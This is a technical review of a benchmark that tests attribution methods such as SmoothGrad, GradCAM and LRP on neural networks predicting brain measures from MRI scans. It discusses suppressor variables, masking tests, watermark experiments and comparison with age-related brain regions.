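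$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = w_1\, c\, s_1 s_2 + w_2\, s_2^2 = \alpha c s_1 s_2 - \alpha c s_1 s_2 = 0$$

PatternAttribution combines such patterns with the model's weights, and FIRM and M-plots look at how the model's average output changes with a feature's value.

### A corrected measure needs the rest of the brain

Removing shared variation from a brain measure creates the same situation. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the benchmark. Let $x_1$ be what the scan shows about the target region and $x_2$ what it shows about the rest of the brain:

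$$x_1 = g + l, \qquad x_2 = g + e$$

Here $g$ is variation that the whole brain shares, $l$ is variation specific to the region, and $e$ is variation specific to the rest of the brain. They are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The raw measure is $x_1$, and the corrected target is $l$.

If the region looks large, the reason could be $g$ or $l$, and the rest of the brain helps to tell which. The best linear prediction has to satisfy two equations, one for each feature's covariance with the target:

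$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.25\,w_2 = 0$$

The solution is $w_1 = 0.83$ and $w_2 = -0.67$. The model predicts an $l$ of only 0.17 for someone whose region and rest of the brain are both one unit above average, and 1.17 if the rest of the brain is instead half a unit below average.

| What the model can see | R² |
|---|---|
| Only the rest of the brain | 0 |
| Only the region | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.83 |

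This target passes the region-masking test (first row) perfectly, yet the full model relies heavily on the rest of the brain. A faithful gradient map puts 0.67/(0.83 + 0.67), or 44%, of its score outside the region, so its RMA is 0.56. The masking test shows that the region is necessary for the prediction, but it doesn't rule out that the model also uses other parts of the brain.

The real correction subtracts what the other brain measures predict, because $g$ cannot be observed. In the example, the target becomes $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$. Its definition now includes the rest of the brain, which makes the dependence even more direct, although the rest of the brain still has an R² of 0 by itself. The ideal weights are 1 and −0.8, which again puts 44% of the score outside the region.

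A network would have to estimate a weighted sum of measures from nearly every other fold to predict the corrected area of the gyrus rectus perfectly. The sum is much simpler for the brain stem because only 15 components were removed. Suppressors could therefore matter more for the cortical targets, but the networks trained on those targets are also less accurate and may not have learned to use suppressors.

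The real networks probably depend on the rest of the brain less than this example suggests. Aligning the scans stretches every brain to roughly the same overall size, so the network may not have to estimate head size. The region may also contain clues to the shared variation, such as a tissue brightness that changes with age. The benchmark does not measure how much the networks still depend on the rest of the brain.

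### Spread-out and compact suppressors

The benchmark's cutoff at the 99th percentile may remove the 44% from its scores. Suppose $x_1$ is the average of 10 voxels and $x_2$ the average of 1,000. Each voxel in the region has a gradient of 0.083, and each voxel outside has a gradient of 0.00067 in absolute value, which is 125 times smaller. Together, the outside voxels still make up 44% of the total absolute gradient. But keeping the top 1% of the 1,010 voxels leaves ten, all of them in the region, so the RMA rises from 0.56 to 1.00 even though the model relies on the rest of the brain as much as before.

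At the benchmark's image size, the result depends on how compact the suppressor is. This example assumes the same weights as before, about 8,400 voxels for the left caudate with its margin, and a cutoff that keeps 72,000 voxels.

| Where the suppressor is | RMA before the cutoff | RMA after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the rest of the brain | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| In one structure of 20,000 voxels | 0.56 | 0.56 |

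Even if both maps were correct, a network that judged overall shrinkage from the whole brain would get a nearly perfect RMA, while one that judged it from the ventricles would not. A high RMA is therefore weak evidence that the network uses only the region, and a low RMA does not prove that the attribution method failed.

The FPR is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares individual voxels instead of totals. In the example, a distant suppressor would count as a false positive only if it were smaller than about 6,700 voxels, since a larger one would have lower scores per voxel than the caudate. Suppressors can have larger weights than in this example, so larger ones could also count as false positives, but suppressors are a less likely explanation for a high FPR than for a low RMA.

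The benchmark compares methods on the same networks, so if a network uses a suppressor, most of the methods should mark it to some extent. Suppressors alone therefore do not easily explain why one method would score far worse than another. They could explain part of a gap, because some methods multiply the gradient by the voxel's brightness and others do not.

### What the map is for

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their supplement. A network can in principle estimate a raw measure from the target region alone. The correction removes the proxy features, but the network must then compare the region with the rest of the brain. They call this "a plausible source for relevance attributions outside the target-regions mask". They consider the corrected task more realistic because doctors also have to judge a structure's volume against the general shrinkage that comes with age.

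The benchmark paper still counts these attributions as errors. It regards suppressors as "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and argues that biomedical maps should prioritize regions directly related to the target. The suppressor papers take a similar position, and Haufe is also an author of the benchmark. But the benchmark's position conflicts with the main text's claim that the prediction depends only on the target region.

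The argument for leaving suppressors out is that readers will misunderstand them. Wilming's group points out that researchers usually interpret a highlighted brain region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that counterfactual explanations can recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the real-world target. If a map for a hippocampal measure marked the ventricles, a reader might look for a biological link that does not exist.

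The argument for marking places outside the region is that the model depends on them. In the worked example, a scanner fault that raised $x_2$ by one unit would lower every prediction by 0.67. Someone trying to find out why the model failed at a new hospital would need to know this, and a map confined to the region would not show it.

The second argument seems stronger for a test of attribution methods, because these methods are supposed to explain a particular network. Marking tissue related to the target doesn't require a network, and the group's own correlation maps already do it well for most targets. A good score for marking such tissue could show that a map is useful, but not that it explains the network's prediction.

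Requiring each feature to have a statistical relationship with the target can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether two independent quantities, each symmetric around zero, have the same sign. The label is independent of each quantity alone, but the two together determine it. A rule that tests one feature at a time would reject both. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its definition covers single features and that more complex cases need further work.

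### Removing suppressors from a map

Gjølbye and colleagues developed a method called PatternLocal, which tries to extend Pattern to nonlinear models and individual images. It works like this:

1. Simplify the image, usually by dividing it into small patches called superpixels.
2. Fit a simple linear model that imitates the network near this image, using a method such as LIME. Call its weights $w$.
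3. Apply those weights to the training images to get an output $\tilde{y}$ for each, and give more weight to training images that resemble the one in question.
4. Score each patch by how strongly it varies with that output:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The covariance and variance use the weights from step 3, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. The method uses the imitation's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the network.

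The group illustrates it by adding a disturbance $d$ to a sign problem like the one above. The three features are $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. Up to a common factor, the gradient of their smooth classifier is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1$ is 1 and $s_2$ is −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the disturbance gets twice the weight of either informative feature. PatternLocal gives (−1, 1, 0).

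This exact zero depends on a simplification in the derivation, which uses the covariances of the whole dataset even though the method gives more weight to nearby examples. In a small neighbourhood the features are less correlated, so the cancellation is only partial. As the neighbourhood becomes very small, PatternLocal's output approaches the original weights. In the group's simulation, the disturbance's average score was almost zero, so the correction can work well in practice, though this depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

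They also tested it on the smaller artificial-lesion images, again measuring the share of the score outside the lesions and the distance the score would have to move. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

| Method | Outside, all scores | Distance, all scores | Outside, top scores | Distance, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 96.9% | 16.6% | 82.7% | 10.2% |
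| LIME | 97.1% | 17.1% | 97.6% | 19.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.4% | 10.1% | 53.8% | 16.6% |
| Plain gradient | 93.3% | 12.4% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| Sobel edge filter | 95.0% | 13.7% | 100.0% | 27.6% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal does worse than the edge filter. With only the top scores, it has the shortest distance of any method tested, but all five gradient-based methods still put a smaller share outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both of their benchmarks, but these numbers do not support that conclusion for the brain images.

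The comparison with LIME is fairer, because both methods have to score whole patches, and lesions often cross patch boundaries. PatternLocal is clearly better than LIME on the top scores. It also did better than the other attribution methods on most of the simpler images of geometric shapes. In one experiment, the group gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise, which creates suppressors. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal corrects for suppressors in particular.

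The group tuned PatternLocal's settings on validation images with known lesions, over 200 trials. Someone with a real brain scan would have no known lesions to tune against. The other methods had fewer settings to tune or none, so the tuning may have favoured PatternLocal.

Methods of this kind can mark places the model ignores, which is a bigger concern for testing explanations. In the worked example, the rest of the brain has a covariance of 0 with the best model's output, so Pattern marks only the region, as intended. But suppose a network had learned to use only the region, with a weight of 0.5. The rest of the brain would still vary with the network's output, because both contain $g$. Pattern would give the region a score of 1 and the rest 0.5, so a third of the map would lie in tissue the network does not use. The gradient would correctly mark nothing outside the region.

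### Checking the trained network

Scores outside the region can also come from the attribution method itself. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no training images. The watermark was informative only in the first condition, but five attribution methods, including two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average score in all three. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training.

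If the methods mostly respond to bright or sharply outlined features, as the group concludes, a map might mark the ventricles simply because they stand out. Part of the effect could still be faithful, since an unfamiliar watermark can change a network's output. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when half the test images had one. The group did not test SmoothGrad.

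A map alone isn't enough to tell a suppressor from a feature that merely stands out, so the network itself has to be tested. One way is to reverse the masking test by training a new network on the region alone. If the new network predicts the corrected measure as well as the original does, the rest of the brain isn't needed for the prediction, though the original network may still use it. In the worked example, R² would drop from 0.83 for the original network to 0.50 for the new one.

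A rough check needs no further training. The corrected measure is what remains after the regression, so a linear prediction from the raw measure alone can reach an R² of at most

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{variance of the corrected measure}}{\text{variance of the raw measure}}$$

The network for the caudate reached 0.88. If the correction removed more than 12% of the variance in caudate volume, the raw volume alone could not explain that result. The network would also need information from the rest of the brain, or from clues within the region and the way the scan was aligned.

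The most direct check is to leave the trained network unchanged and alter only the tissue outside the region. In the worked example, the results would be:

| Change to the rest of the brain | R² of the same model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Replaced with the average | 0.28 |
| Replaced with another person's | −0.28 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average for everyone. The model passes the region-masking test, but this check shows that it depends on the rest of the brain.

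With real scans, pasting in another person's tissue would leave a visible seam, and the network might respond to the seam rather than the tissue. Small, smooth changes would be safer, such as widening the ventricles by a few percent while keeping the caudate fixed. They would also test the maps more precisely, because the gradient predicts how much the output should change. If a map marks the ventricles but realistic changes to them don't affect the output, the map is probably wrong. If the output changes by about as much as the gradient predicts, the marks are correct and the benchmark should not count them as errors.

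## What the benchmark found

SmoothGrad ranked the right region near the top in almost every scan. LRP often gave high scores to places far from the target, and GradCAM often missed the target altogether. Siegel and colleagues conclude that GradCAM and LRP, the two methods brain researchers use most, are unreliable in their standard forms. The evidence is strongest for targets that measure a single region.

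### Eight single regions

The paper's tables of hits and false positives cover eight of the ten targets, leaving out the brain stem and the left lateral ventricle. Omitting the brain stem is reasonable because it failed the region-masking test. But the ventricle passed, and leaving it out may make LRP look slightly worse than it is, since the group reports that LRP did unusually well on both structures.

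The first table gives the true positive rate (TPR), the share of scans in which the target ranks among the three highest-scoring regions. A ResNet-50 has four blocks of layers, and the researchers computed GradCAM maps from the end of each. Standard GradCAM uses the last block.

| Target | GradCAM, block 1 | GradCAM, block 2 | GradCAM, block 3 | GradCAM, block 4 | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
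| Pallidum, intensity | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
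| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

SmoothGrad does as well on the short insular gyrus, where the network accounts for only 27% of the differences between people, as on the caudate, where the network accounts for 88%. SmoothGrad can apparently find the right region even when the network isn't very accurate.

GradCAM is erratic. The standard version finds the caudate in 84% of scans but never finds the nearby putamen. The putamen's TPR of 0.00 is below the 3% expected by chance, so the maps must be consistently marking the same wrong places. The coarse grid could explain this. Several structures share one grid cell about 3 cm wide, and because the scans are aligned, each structure falls in nearly the same cell in everyone. The enlarged map then peaks at about the same spot in most people, and the structures there rank highest. A small shift in the peak could change a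 structure's TPR from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Siegel and colleagues argue that resolution is not the cause, because the earlier blocks have finer grids and do no better. But GradCAM averages the gradient over all positions, which discards information in earlier blocks, where the gradient varies with position. Averaging loses nothing after the last block, because a standard ResNet averages each feature map there before making its prediction, so the gradient is the same at every position. The poor results from earlier blocks are therefore weak evidence against resolution as the cause. Whatever the cause, GradCAM is a poor choice for locating structures this small.

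The second table gives the false positive rate (FPR), which measures how often a map has higher values far from the target (more than 2 cm away) than near it. The four versions of LRP combine two rules for the middle layers with two options for the first layer. The last row is the average over the eight targets.

| Target | LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | Same, flat first layer | LRP, z-plus | Same, flat first layer | SmoothGrad |
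|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
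| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Every version of LRP does worse than SmoothGrad on every target. For the short insular gyrus, LRP's rates are close to what a random map would get. The group describes widespread patterns in the maps, often on both sides of the brain.

The table gives little support for the idea that the networks really used those distant places. If they had to compare the target with the rest of the brain, LRP's FPRs should be highest for the gyrus rectus, whose correction removed 425 components, but they are lowest there. The best argument against the idea is that SmoothGrad rarely marks distant places when applied to the same networks. SmoothGrad could miss a feature if the output had stopped responding to small changes in it, but this would have to happen for nearly every person and target. Inaccurate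 networks don't explain LRP's distant errors either, because LRP makes fewer of them on the orbital gyrus and the gyrus rectus, which the networks predict fairly poorly, than on the caudate, which they predict very well.

SmoothGrad's one weak result is its false positive rate of 0.22 for the right postcentral gyrus. SmoothGrad may sometimes mark the left postcentral gyrus. That would raise the false positive rate but probably not lower the true positive rate, which appears to count either side as a hit.

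### The missing main score

The tables leave out the benchmark's main score, relevance mass accuracy (RMA), which measures how much of a map is in the right place. The charts show only rescaled values, and the text refers readers to separate files for the originals. The public record of Siegel and colleagues' preprint lists only one version, from August 2025, and no such files. The paper's links to its code and data are placeholders. Readers therefore can't tell how large SmoothGrad's lead in RMA is.

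The group averaged each method's RMA over the tasks and found SmoothGrad significantly better than every version of LRP and GradCAM, with p-values below 0.00001. But most tasks have thousands of test scans, which makes the averages very precise. The significance test mainly shows that the same networks would give the same ranking on other people's scans, not that the ranking would hold for other targets or retrained networks.

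The FPR table is more informative about other targets. If SmoothGrad and a given version of LRP were equally good, SmoothGrad would beat it on all eight targets by chance about once in 256 times. This estimate is rough because the targets are not fully independent.

### Diseases made from two measures

Real diseases often affect several parts of the brain at once. To imitate this without editing the scans, the group invented two "artificial diseases", each defined by one cortical and one subcortical measure. People with the first disease have a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate, while those with the second have a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. All four are corrected measures. The group assigned the labels as follows:

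1. Rank everyone on both measures.
2. Remove anyone who falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure, which leaves about 64% of people.
3. Label someone a patient if they are above the 60th percentile on the cortical measure and at or below the 40th on the subcortical one.
4. Label everyone else a control.

| | Patients | Controls | Accuracy of always answering "control" | Network's accuracy |
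|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 7,407 | 21,839 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Disease 2 | 7,258 | 22,010 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The networks beat the trivial answer by only eight and five percentage points, but this shows that they used information about both regions. Patients make up 25.3% and 24.8% of the two groups, almost exactly the quarter expected if the measures were unrelated. A network with perfect information about the size of the caudate and none about the gyrus rectus would correctly label everyone with a large caudate a control. About half the people with a small caudate are patients, so it would be right about half the time for them, and 75% of the time overall. Using only the gyrus rectus would give the same result. To do better, a network has to use both, so a good method's maps should mark both regions, at least in some people.

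The group reports that SmoothGrad also did well on these tasks, while LRP and GradCAM did poorly. They scored the maps by RMA on a joint mask of the two regions, which cannot show whether a map highlights both. For example, a map with 90% of its score in the caudate and none in the gyrus rectus gets an RMA of 0.90, while a map with 35% in each region gets only 0.70, although it shows the disease better. Separate RMAs for each region would show whether a map highlights both, but the TPR doesn't, because the group calculated it only for single-region targets.

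A map that marks only one region can still be correct for some people. Someone with a very large caudate is labeled a control whatever their gyrus rectus looks like, so the network may hardly respond to the gyrus rectus in that person. The separate scores would be most useful for patients, whose label depends on both regions.

### Lesions in different places

In all the tasks so far, the region that a map should highlight is in nearly the same place in everyone. White matter lesions occur in different places in different people, so they test whether a map can identify the right locations in each person. The group trained a network to predict lesion volume from T2 FLAIR scans, using 35,533 scans for training and 4,436 for testing. The network reached an R² of 0.93.

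A program called BIANCA had already outlined each person's lesions, and these outlines served as the ground truth. The group added no margin around the outlines because lesions differ from healthy tissue mainly in brightness and have no clear boundary.

SmoothGrad located the lesions best, and GradCAM failed again. However, the group acknowledges that SmoothGrad's maps of individual people may be less sharp for lesions than for single structures. The average map in the paper looks clearer than a typical one would because it includes only people above the 99th percentile of lesion volume (about 44 people if all came from the test set) and because the group multiplied its values by four to make it easier to see.

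The ground truth is less certain for lesion volume than for the corrected measures, because the group did not remove shared variation from it or run a region-masking test. A network could therefore also use ventricle size or other signs of ageing to predict it. Such proxies alone are very unlikely to give an R² of 0.93, so the network is almost certainly measuring the lesions. But it may also use other tissue, so some attribution scores outside the lesions could be faithful.

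The target and the outlines may also cover different lesions. The paper describes the target as overall lesion load, but the UK Biobank measure it used covers only lesions around the ventricles. If the outlines also include lesions deeper in the white matter, as the description suggests, a map gets credit for marking lesions that don't count towards the target. This probably affects the scores more than the ranking, since every method gets the same credit.

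### The comparison with photographs

Siegel and colleagues attribute the failures to a domain mismatch, meaning that GradCAM and LRP suit photographs but not brain scans. GradCAM relies on a network building up objects from simpler parts, so that the last layers show where the object is. But a lesion is only a patch of unusually bright voxels, which a network may not need many layers to recognise. LRP's developers settled on combinations of rules that draw clean outlines around objects in photographs. But brightness often changes gradually at the edge of a deep brain structure, so these rules may highlight sharper edges elsewhere.

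To test this, the group ran the same methods on ImageNet photographs, using the two-dimensional version of ResNet-50 and outlines of the main object as ground truth. They started with 12,419 outlines and excluded objects that filled more than half the image, which left 7,769. The ranking reversed. LRP and GradCAM got high RMAs, and SmoothGrad got comparatively low ones.

These results are good evidence that an attribution method's success on photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the two tests differ in other ways.

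The targets differ greatly in size. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, GradCAM's standard grid has 7 × 7 cells, so an object that fills a fifth of the image covers about ten cells. The caudate fills about an eighth of one cell. GradCAM might do just as badly on photographs if the task depended on something that small.

The group also took absolute values of the maps for brain scans, but for photographs they added up the three colour channels and discarded negative scores. Discarding negative scores makes sense for LRP, where they mean evidence against the object. A negative SmoothGrad score means only that brightening the pixel would lower the network's score for the object. If the object is a black dog, the pixels with negative scores could be the right ones. Adding the channels can also make positive and negative gradients cancel. The processing probably put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage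 on photographs.

The ground truth for photographs is also weaker, because a network may use the background, as the wolf classifier did. A method that traced the most prominent object would get a high RMA whether or not it was faithful.

The difference between predicting a label and predicting a number is probably not the main cause. LRP and GradCAM also did poorly on the artificial diseases, where the model predicts a label, as it does in the photograph task.

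### Suspected faults in the LRP rules

For LRP, the group suggests three more specific causes:

- The rules may favour sharp edges, such as those between tissue and the fluid in the ventricles.
- They ignore or play down negative contributions.
- Voxels with extreme brightness may receive inflated scores.

The group has not tested these causes separately, but the FPR table allows a partial check because it compares several combinations of rules.

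In the first layer, the flat rule ignores each voxel's brightness. The other rules multiply brightness by a weight, so an extreme value can lead to a high score. Switching to the flat rule lowered the FPR for all eight targets with both sets of rules, on average by about a third with alpha 2, beta 1 and by about a quarter with z-plus. This is consistent with extreme values causing some of the errors. But the flat rule also spreads scores over neighbouring voxels, which would flatten isolated peaks whatever their cause.

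The evidence on negative contributions is weaker. Z-plus, which ignores them, had a higher FPR than alpha 2, beta 1 in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the average gap was only 0.02 with the ordinary first layer and 0.06 with the flat one.

Input × Gradient keeps negative contributions in full, and the group reports that it performed strongly. Because it is equivalent to the simplest version of LRP, LRP's problems probably come from its more elaborate rules rather than from passing scores back through the network. LRP's good results on the ventricles and brain stem are consistent with a preference for edges, but the results in the table cannot separate this from the other causes.

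The z-plus rule may be a fourth cause. Under this rule, every neuron divides its score into positive shares, so each step works like a weighted average. Over dozens of layers, this averaging could remove most of what the last layers contributed and leave a map that depends mainly on the image and the early layers. The map would then look similar whatever the network predicted.

Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can give a score to an input that has no effect on the output. The flat rule, for example, gives a voxel with zero weight the same score as its neighbours. But this moves scores by only a few millimetres, and the versions with the flat rule had fewer distant errors. This flaw is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for LRP's high FPR.

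The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds that brain studies have used many different LRP rules with little obvious justification. It cites work that favoured z-plus for detecting Alzheimer's disease, although z-plus has the highest average FPR in the benchmark. Both findings could be right if the earlier work judged maps by whether they looked clinically sensible. Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles, so a map that marked their edges for the wrong reason would still look convincing.

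### Watermarks that every method marked

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues (February 2026) suggests a broader explanation, that attribution maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. The group used 9,600 photographs and trained 25 small networks for each of three conditions, with watermarks mostly on dog photographs, balanced between dogs and cats, or absent.

The networks learned different things. Networks trained with watermarks mostly on dogs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. Those trained with balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

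The maps should reflect this difference. For watermarked pictures of cats, the table shows the average score per pixel in the watermarked area relative to the average for the whole image.

| Method | Mostly on dogs | Balanced | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
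| LRP, alpha-beta | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The watermark area scored only slightly higher when the watermark was informative than when it was balanced. It scored highest for networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to rely on them. When the image had no watermark, the same area scored close to the image average.

The group attributes 2% to 3% of the variation in scores to an informative watermark. This figure is misleadingly low because the calculation includes pictures without a watermark, whose scores differ much less between conditions. A rough calculation for watermarked pictures alone, based on the published averages and standard errors, gives about 9% to 19%, with the highest figure for alpha-beta LRP. Even by the group's own method, comparing balanced watermarks with no watermarks gives 10% to 33%. This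 suggests that networks learn to discount an uninformative watermark, and that the maps partly reflect this.

The maps therefore depend more on what the network learned than the headline figure suggests. But someone looking at a single map could not tell whether it came from a network that relied on the watermark, with a score of 2.1, or from one that had no reason to, with a score of 1.8.

In another test, the group reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and accuracy hardly changed. But with Gradient SHAP and epsilon LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it. These methods in effect multiply by the pixel's value, so a bright mark with a value near zero gets a low score. Alpha-beta LRP and Deconvolution still gave the watermark a high score, as an edge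 filter would.

This supports the suspicion that LRP favours edges, since Clark's group used the same alpha and beta settings as two of the versions in the brain benchmark. It also suggests a different reading of the comparison with photographs, in which LRP may follow prominent edges in both kinds of image. In a photograph those edges usually belong to the object, so LRP looks accurate, while in a brain scan they often belong to the ventricles.

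### The same scans with different targets

With eight targets, the brain benchmark can distinguish maps that reflect what a network learned from maps that only highlight visually prominent structures, which a single-target test cannot do. The networks for the eight targets are tested on nearly the same scans, so the ventricles stand out equally whether the network predicts the caudate or the gyrus rectus. If the highlighted region changes with the target, the map must depend on what the network learned.

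An edge filter would give the same map for all eight targets, so its three top-ranked regions could match at most three of them in any scan, for an average TPR of at most 0.375. SmoothGrad's average is 0.99, which prominence alone cannot explain. Standard GradCAM's average is 0.38, about the maximum for a fixed map.

LRP's maps also change somewhat with the target. If they were fixed, their highest peak would stay in one place and count as a false positive for every target more than 2 cm away. But LRP has fairly low FPRs for some targets deep in the brain and some at the front, which would be hard to explain with one fixed peak. Its maps probably combine a real signal from the target with high scores on prominent structures. If so, the errors should be in the same places for every target. Siegel and colleagues name the ventricles and brain stem as likely places, but they don't report how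 similar one person's LRP maps are across targets, which would be easy to check.

The lesion task lacks this protection. Lesions are bright on FLAIR scans, so a method that marked bright spots would score well regardless of what the network had learned. Clark and colleagues raise this concern about brain lesions in general and ask for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background. The corrected measures come much closer to meeting that requirement, so they are the better evidence for SmoothGrad.

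Neither study shows whether SmoothGrad would separate a useful feature from an equally visible useless one. The target regions in the benchmark are always informative, and Clark's experiment, which tests exactly this, doesn't include SmoothGrad. Adding it would take little compute because the networks are small. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, so reversing the brightness scale should affect it less, but it might still mark an unfamiliar watermark that disturbs the network's output.

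### A second network and the limits of scope

Siegel and colleagues repeated their main analyses with DenseNet-121, another common network, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. With the same training procedure, DenseNet was about as accurate as ResNet and gave the same overall pattern, with SmoothGrad doing well and LRP and GradCAM poorly. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to ResNet, but both are convolutional networks trained on the same scans and targets.

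*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) applied eight attribution methods to scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, using several kinds of network. It found that common scores for explanations often reflect the type of network rather than the quality of the explanation. It favours a score based on how stable the maps are when the network is retrained from different random starting points. Siegel and colleagues describe such retraining only for their age models, so GradCAM's TPR of 0.84 for the caudate and 0.00 for the putamen might be quite different with other starting weights.

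The group acknowledges other limits. Almost all the scans were T1-weighted or T2 FLAIR, and none showed brain activity or nerve fibre pathways. The group also did not test transformers, a newer type of network not built around convolutions. All the scans came from UK Biobank's identical scanners, whereas hospital scans vary far more. The University of Tübingen project plans to compare methods across more types of network and on clinically relevant patterns.

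Siegel and colleagues state that their results do not reveal a fundamental flaw in LRP. They recommend treating its current rules as provisional until someone develops versions for brain scans. They discussed the implementation with two of LRP's original developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, which makes a simple coding error less likely. But they tested LRP only with default settings and moved a planned analysis of other settings to a separate manuscript. Better rules might close much of the gap with SmoothGrad.

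## Measured anatomy as a yardstick for models of disease and age

Most researchers who use attribution maps want to explain a diagnosis or an age, not a brain measure such as caudate volume. Brain measures can still help, but only to check the maps once they exist. For example, after a network has learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease and an attribution method has produced its maps, researchers check whether the high scores fall where earlier work found tissue loss. They can compare the maps with a set of regional volumes, a map of tissue loss or a list of regions from the literature.

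This is a different test from predicting a corrected measure, where the location is part of the task and the masking test limits what else the network can use. With a diagnosis, agreement normally requires three things. The map has to mark what the network used, the network has to use tissue that the disease changes, and the reference has to be right about which tissue that is. Even if the reference is right, the comparison can mislead. Suppose it lists only the hippocampus:

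| What the network used | What the map marks | Agrees with the reference | Map is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Hippocampus | Yes | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Ventricles | No | No |
| Outline of the brain | Outline of the brain | No | Yes |
| Outline of the brain | Hippocampus | Yes | No |

In the last two rows, the comparison leads to the wrong conclusion about the map. These cases are realistic because Alzheimer's classifiers trained on skull-stripped scans may well rely on the brain's outline.

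*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) treats the network and the attribution method as a single pipeline for this reason. The researchers pushed chest X-ray pipelines towards and away from agreement with experts' markings and measured the gap between the best and worst cases. In extreme cases, the altered maps spread over most of the image, including areas outside the lungs. The gap was larger for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient, and larger for vision transformers than for DenseNet, while pre-training on other medical images reduced it. Agreement with experts therefore depends on the whole pipeline, not just the attribution method.

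### Seventeen regions out of 101

Siegel and colleagues used a comparison of this kind as the last stage of their benchmark. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict age from the T1-weighted scans of 27,513 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses, then computed attribution maps for another 1,172 healthy people. They compared these maps with a list of 17 regions from a 2011 paper by Walhovd and colleagues on consistent age-related differences in brain volume.

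They ranked 101 regions for each person, using the same rule as for the true positive rate. The score is the share of the person's top 17 regions that are on the list. They averaged the scores across three networks with different starting weights.

If all 17 regions are among the 101, a random ranking would put an average of 17 × 17/101, or about 2.9, of them in the top 17, an overlap of about 17%. But the list includes the cerebral cortex as a single region, and the atlas divides it into 74 folds and grooves on each side. If the whole cortex is not also one of the ranked regions, the overlap expected by chance falls to 16% and the highest possible overlap is 94%.

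But 17% is too easy a baseline because the listed regions cover nearly the whole brain. They include the cortex, the cerebral white matter, both tissues of the cerebellum, the brain stem, seven deep grey structures, four ventricles and the remaining fluid. A high score almost anywhere is therefore in a region that changes with age. A map loses points mainly by ranking individual cortical folds highly, because no single fold is on the list.

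Some simple rankings that ignore the network would do well on this test, assuming all 74 folds and all 17 listed regions are among the 101:

| Ranking | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| All regions at random | 17% |
| The five fluid-filled regions first, then the others at random | 38% |
| The 27 regions that are not cortical folds first, in random order | 63% |

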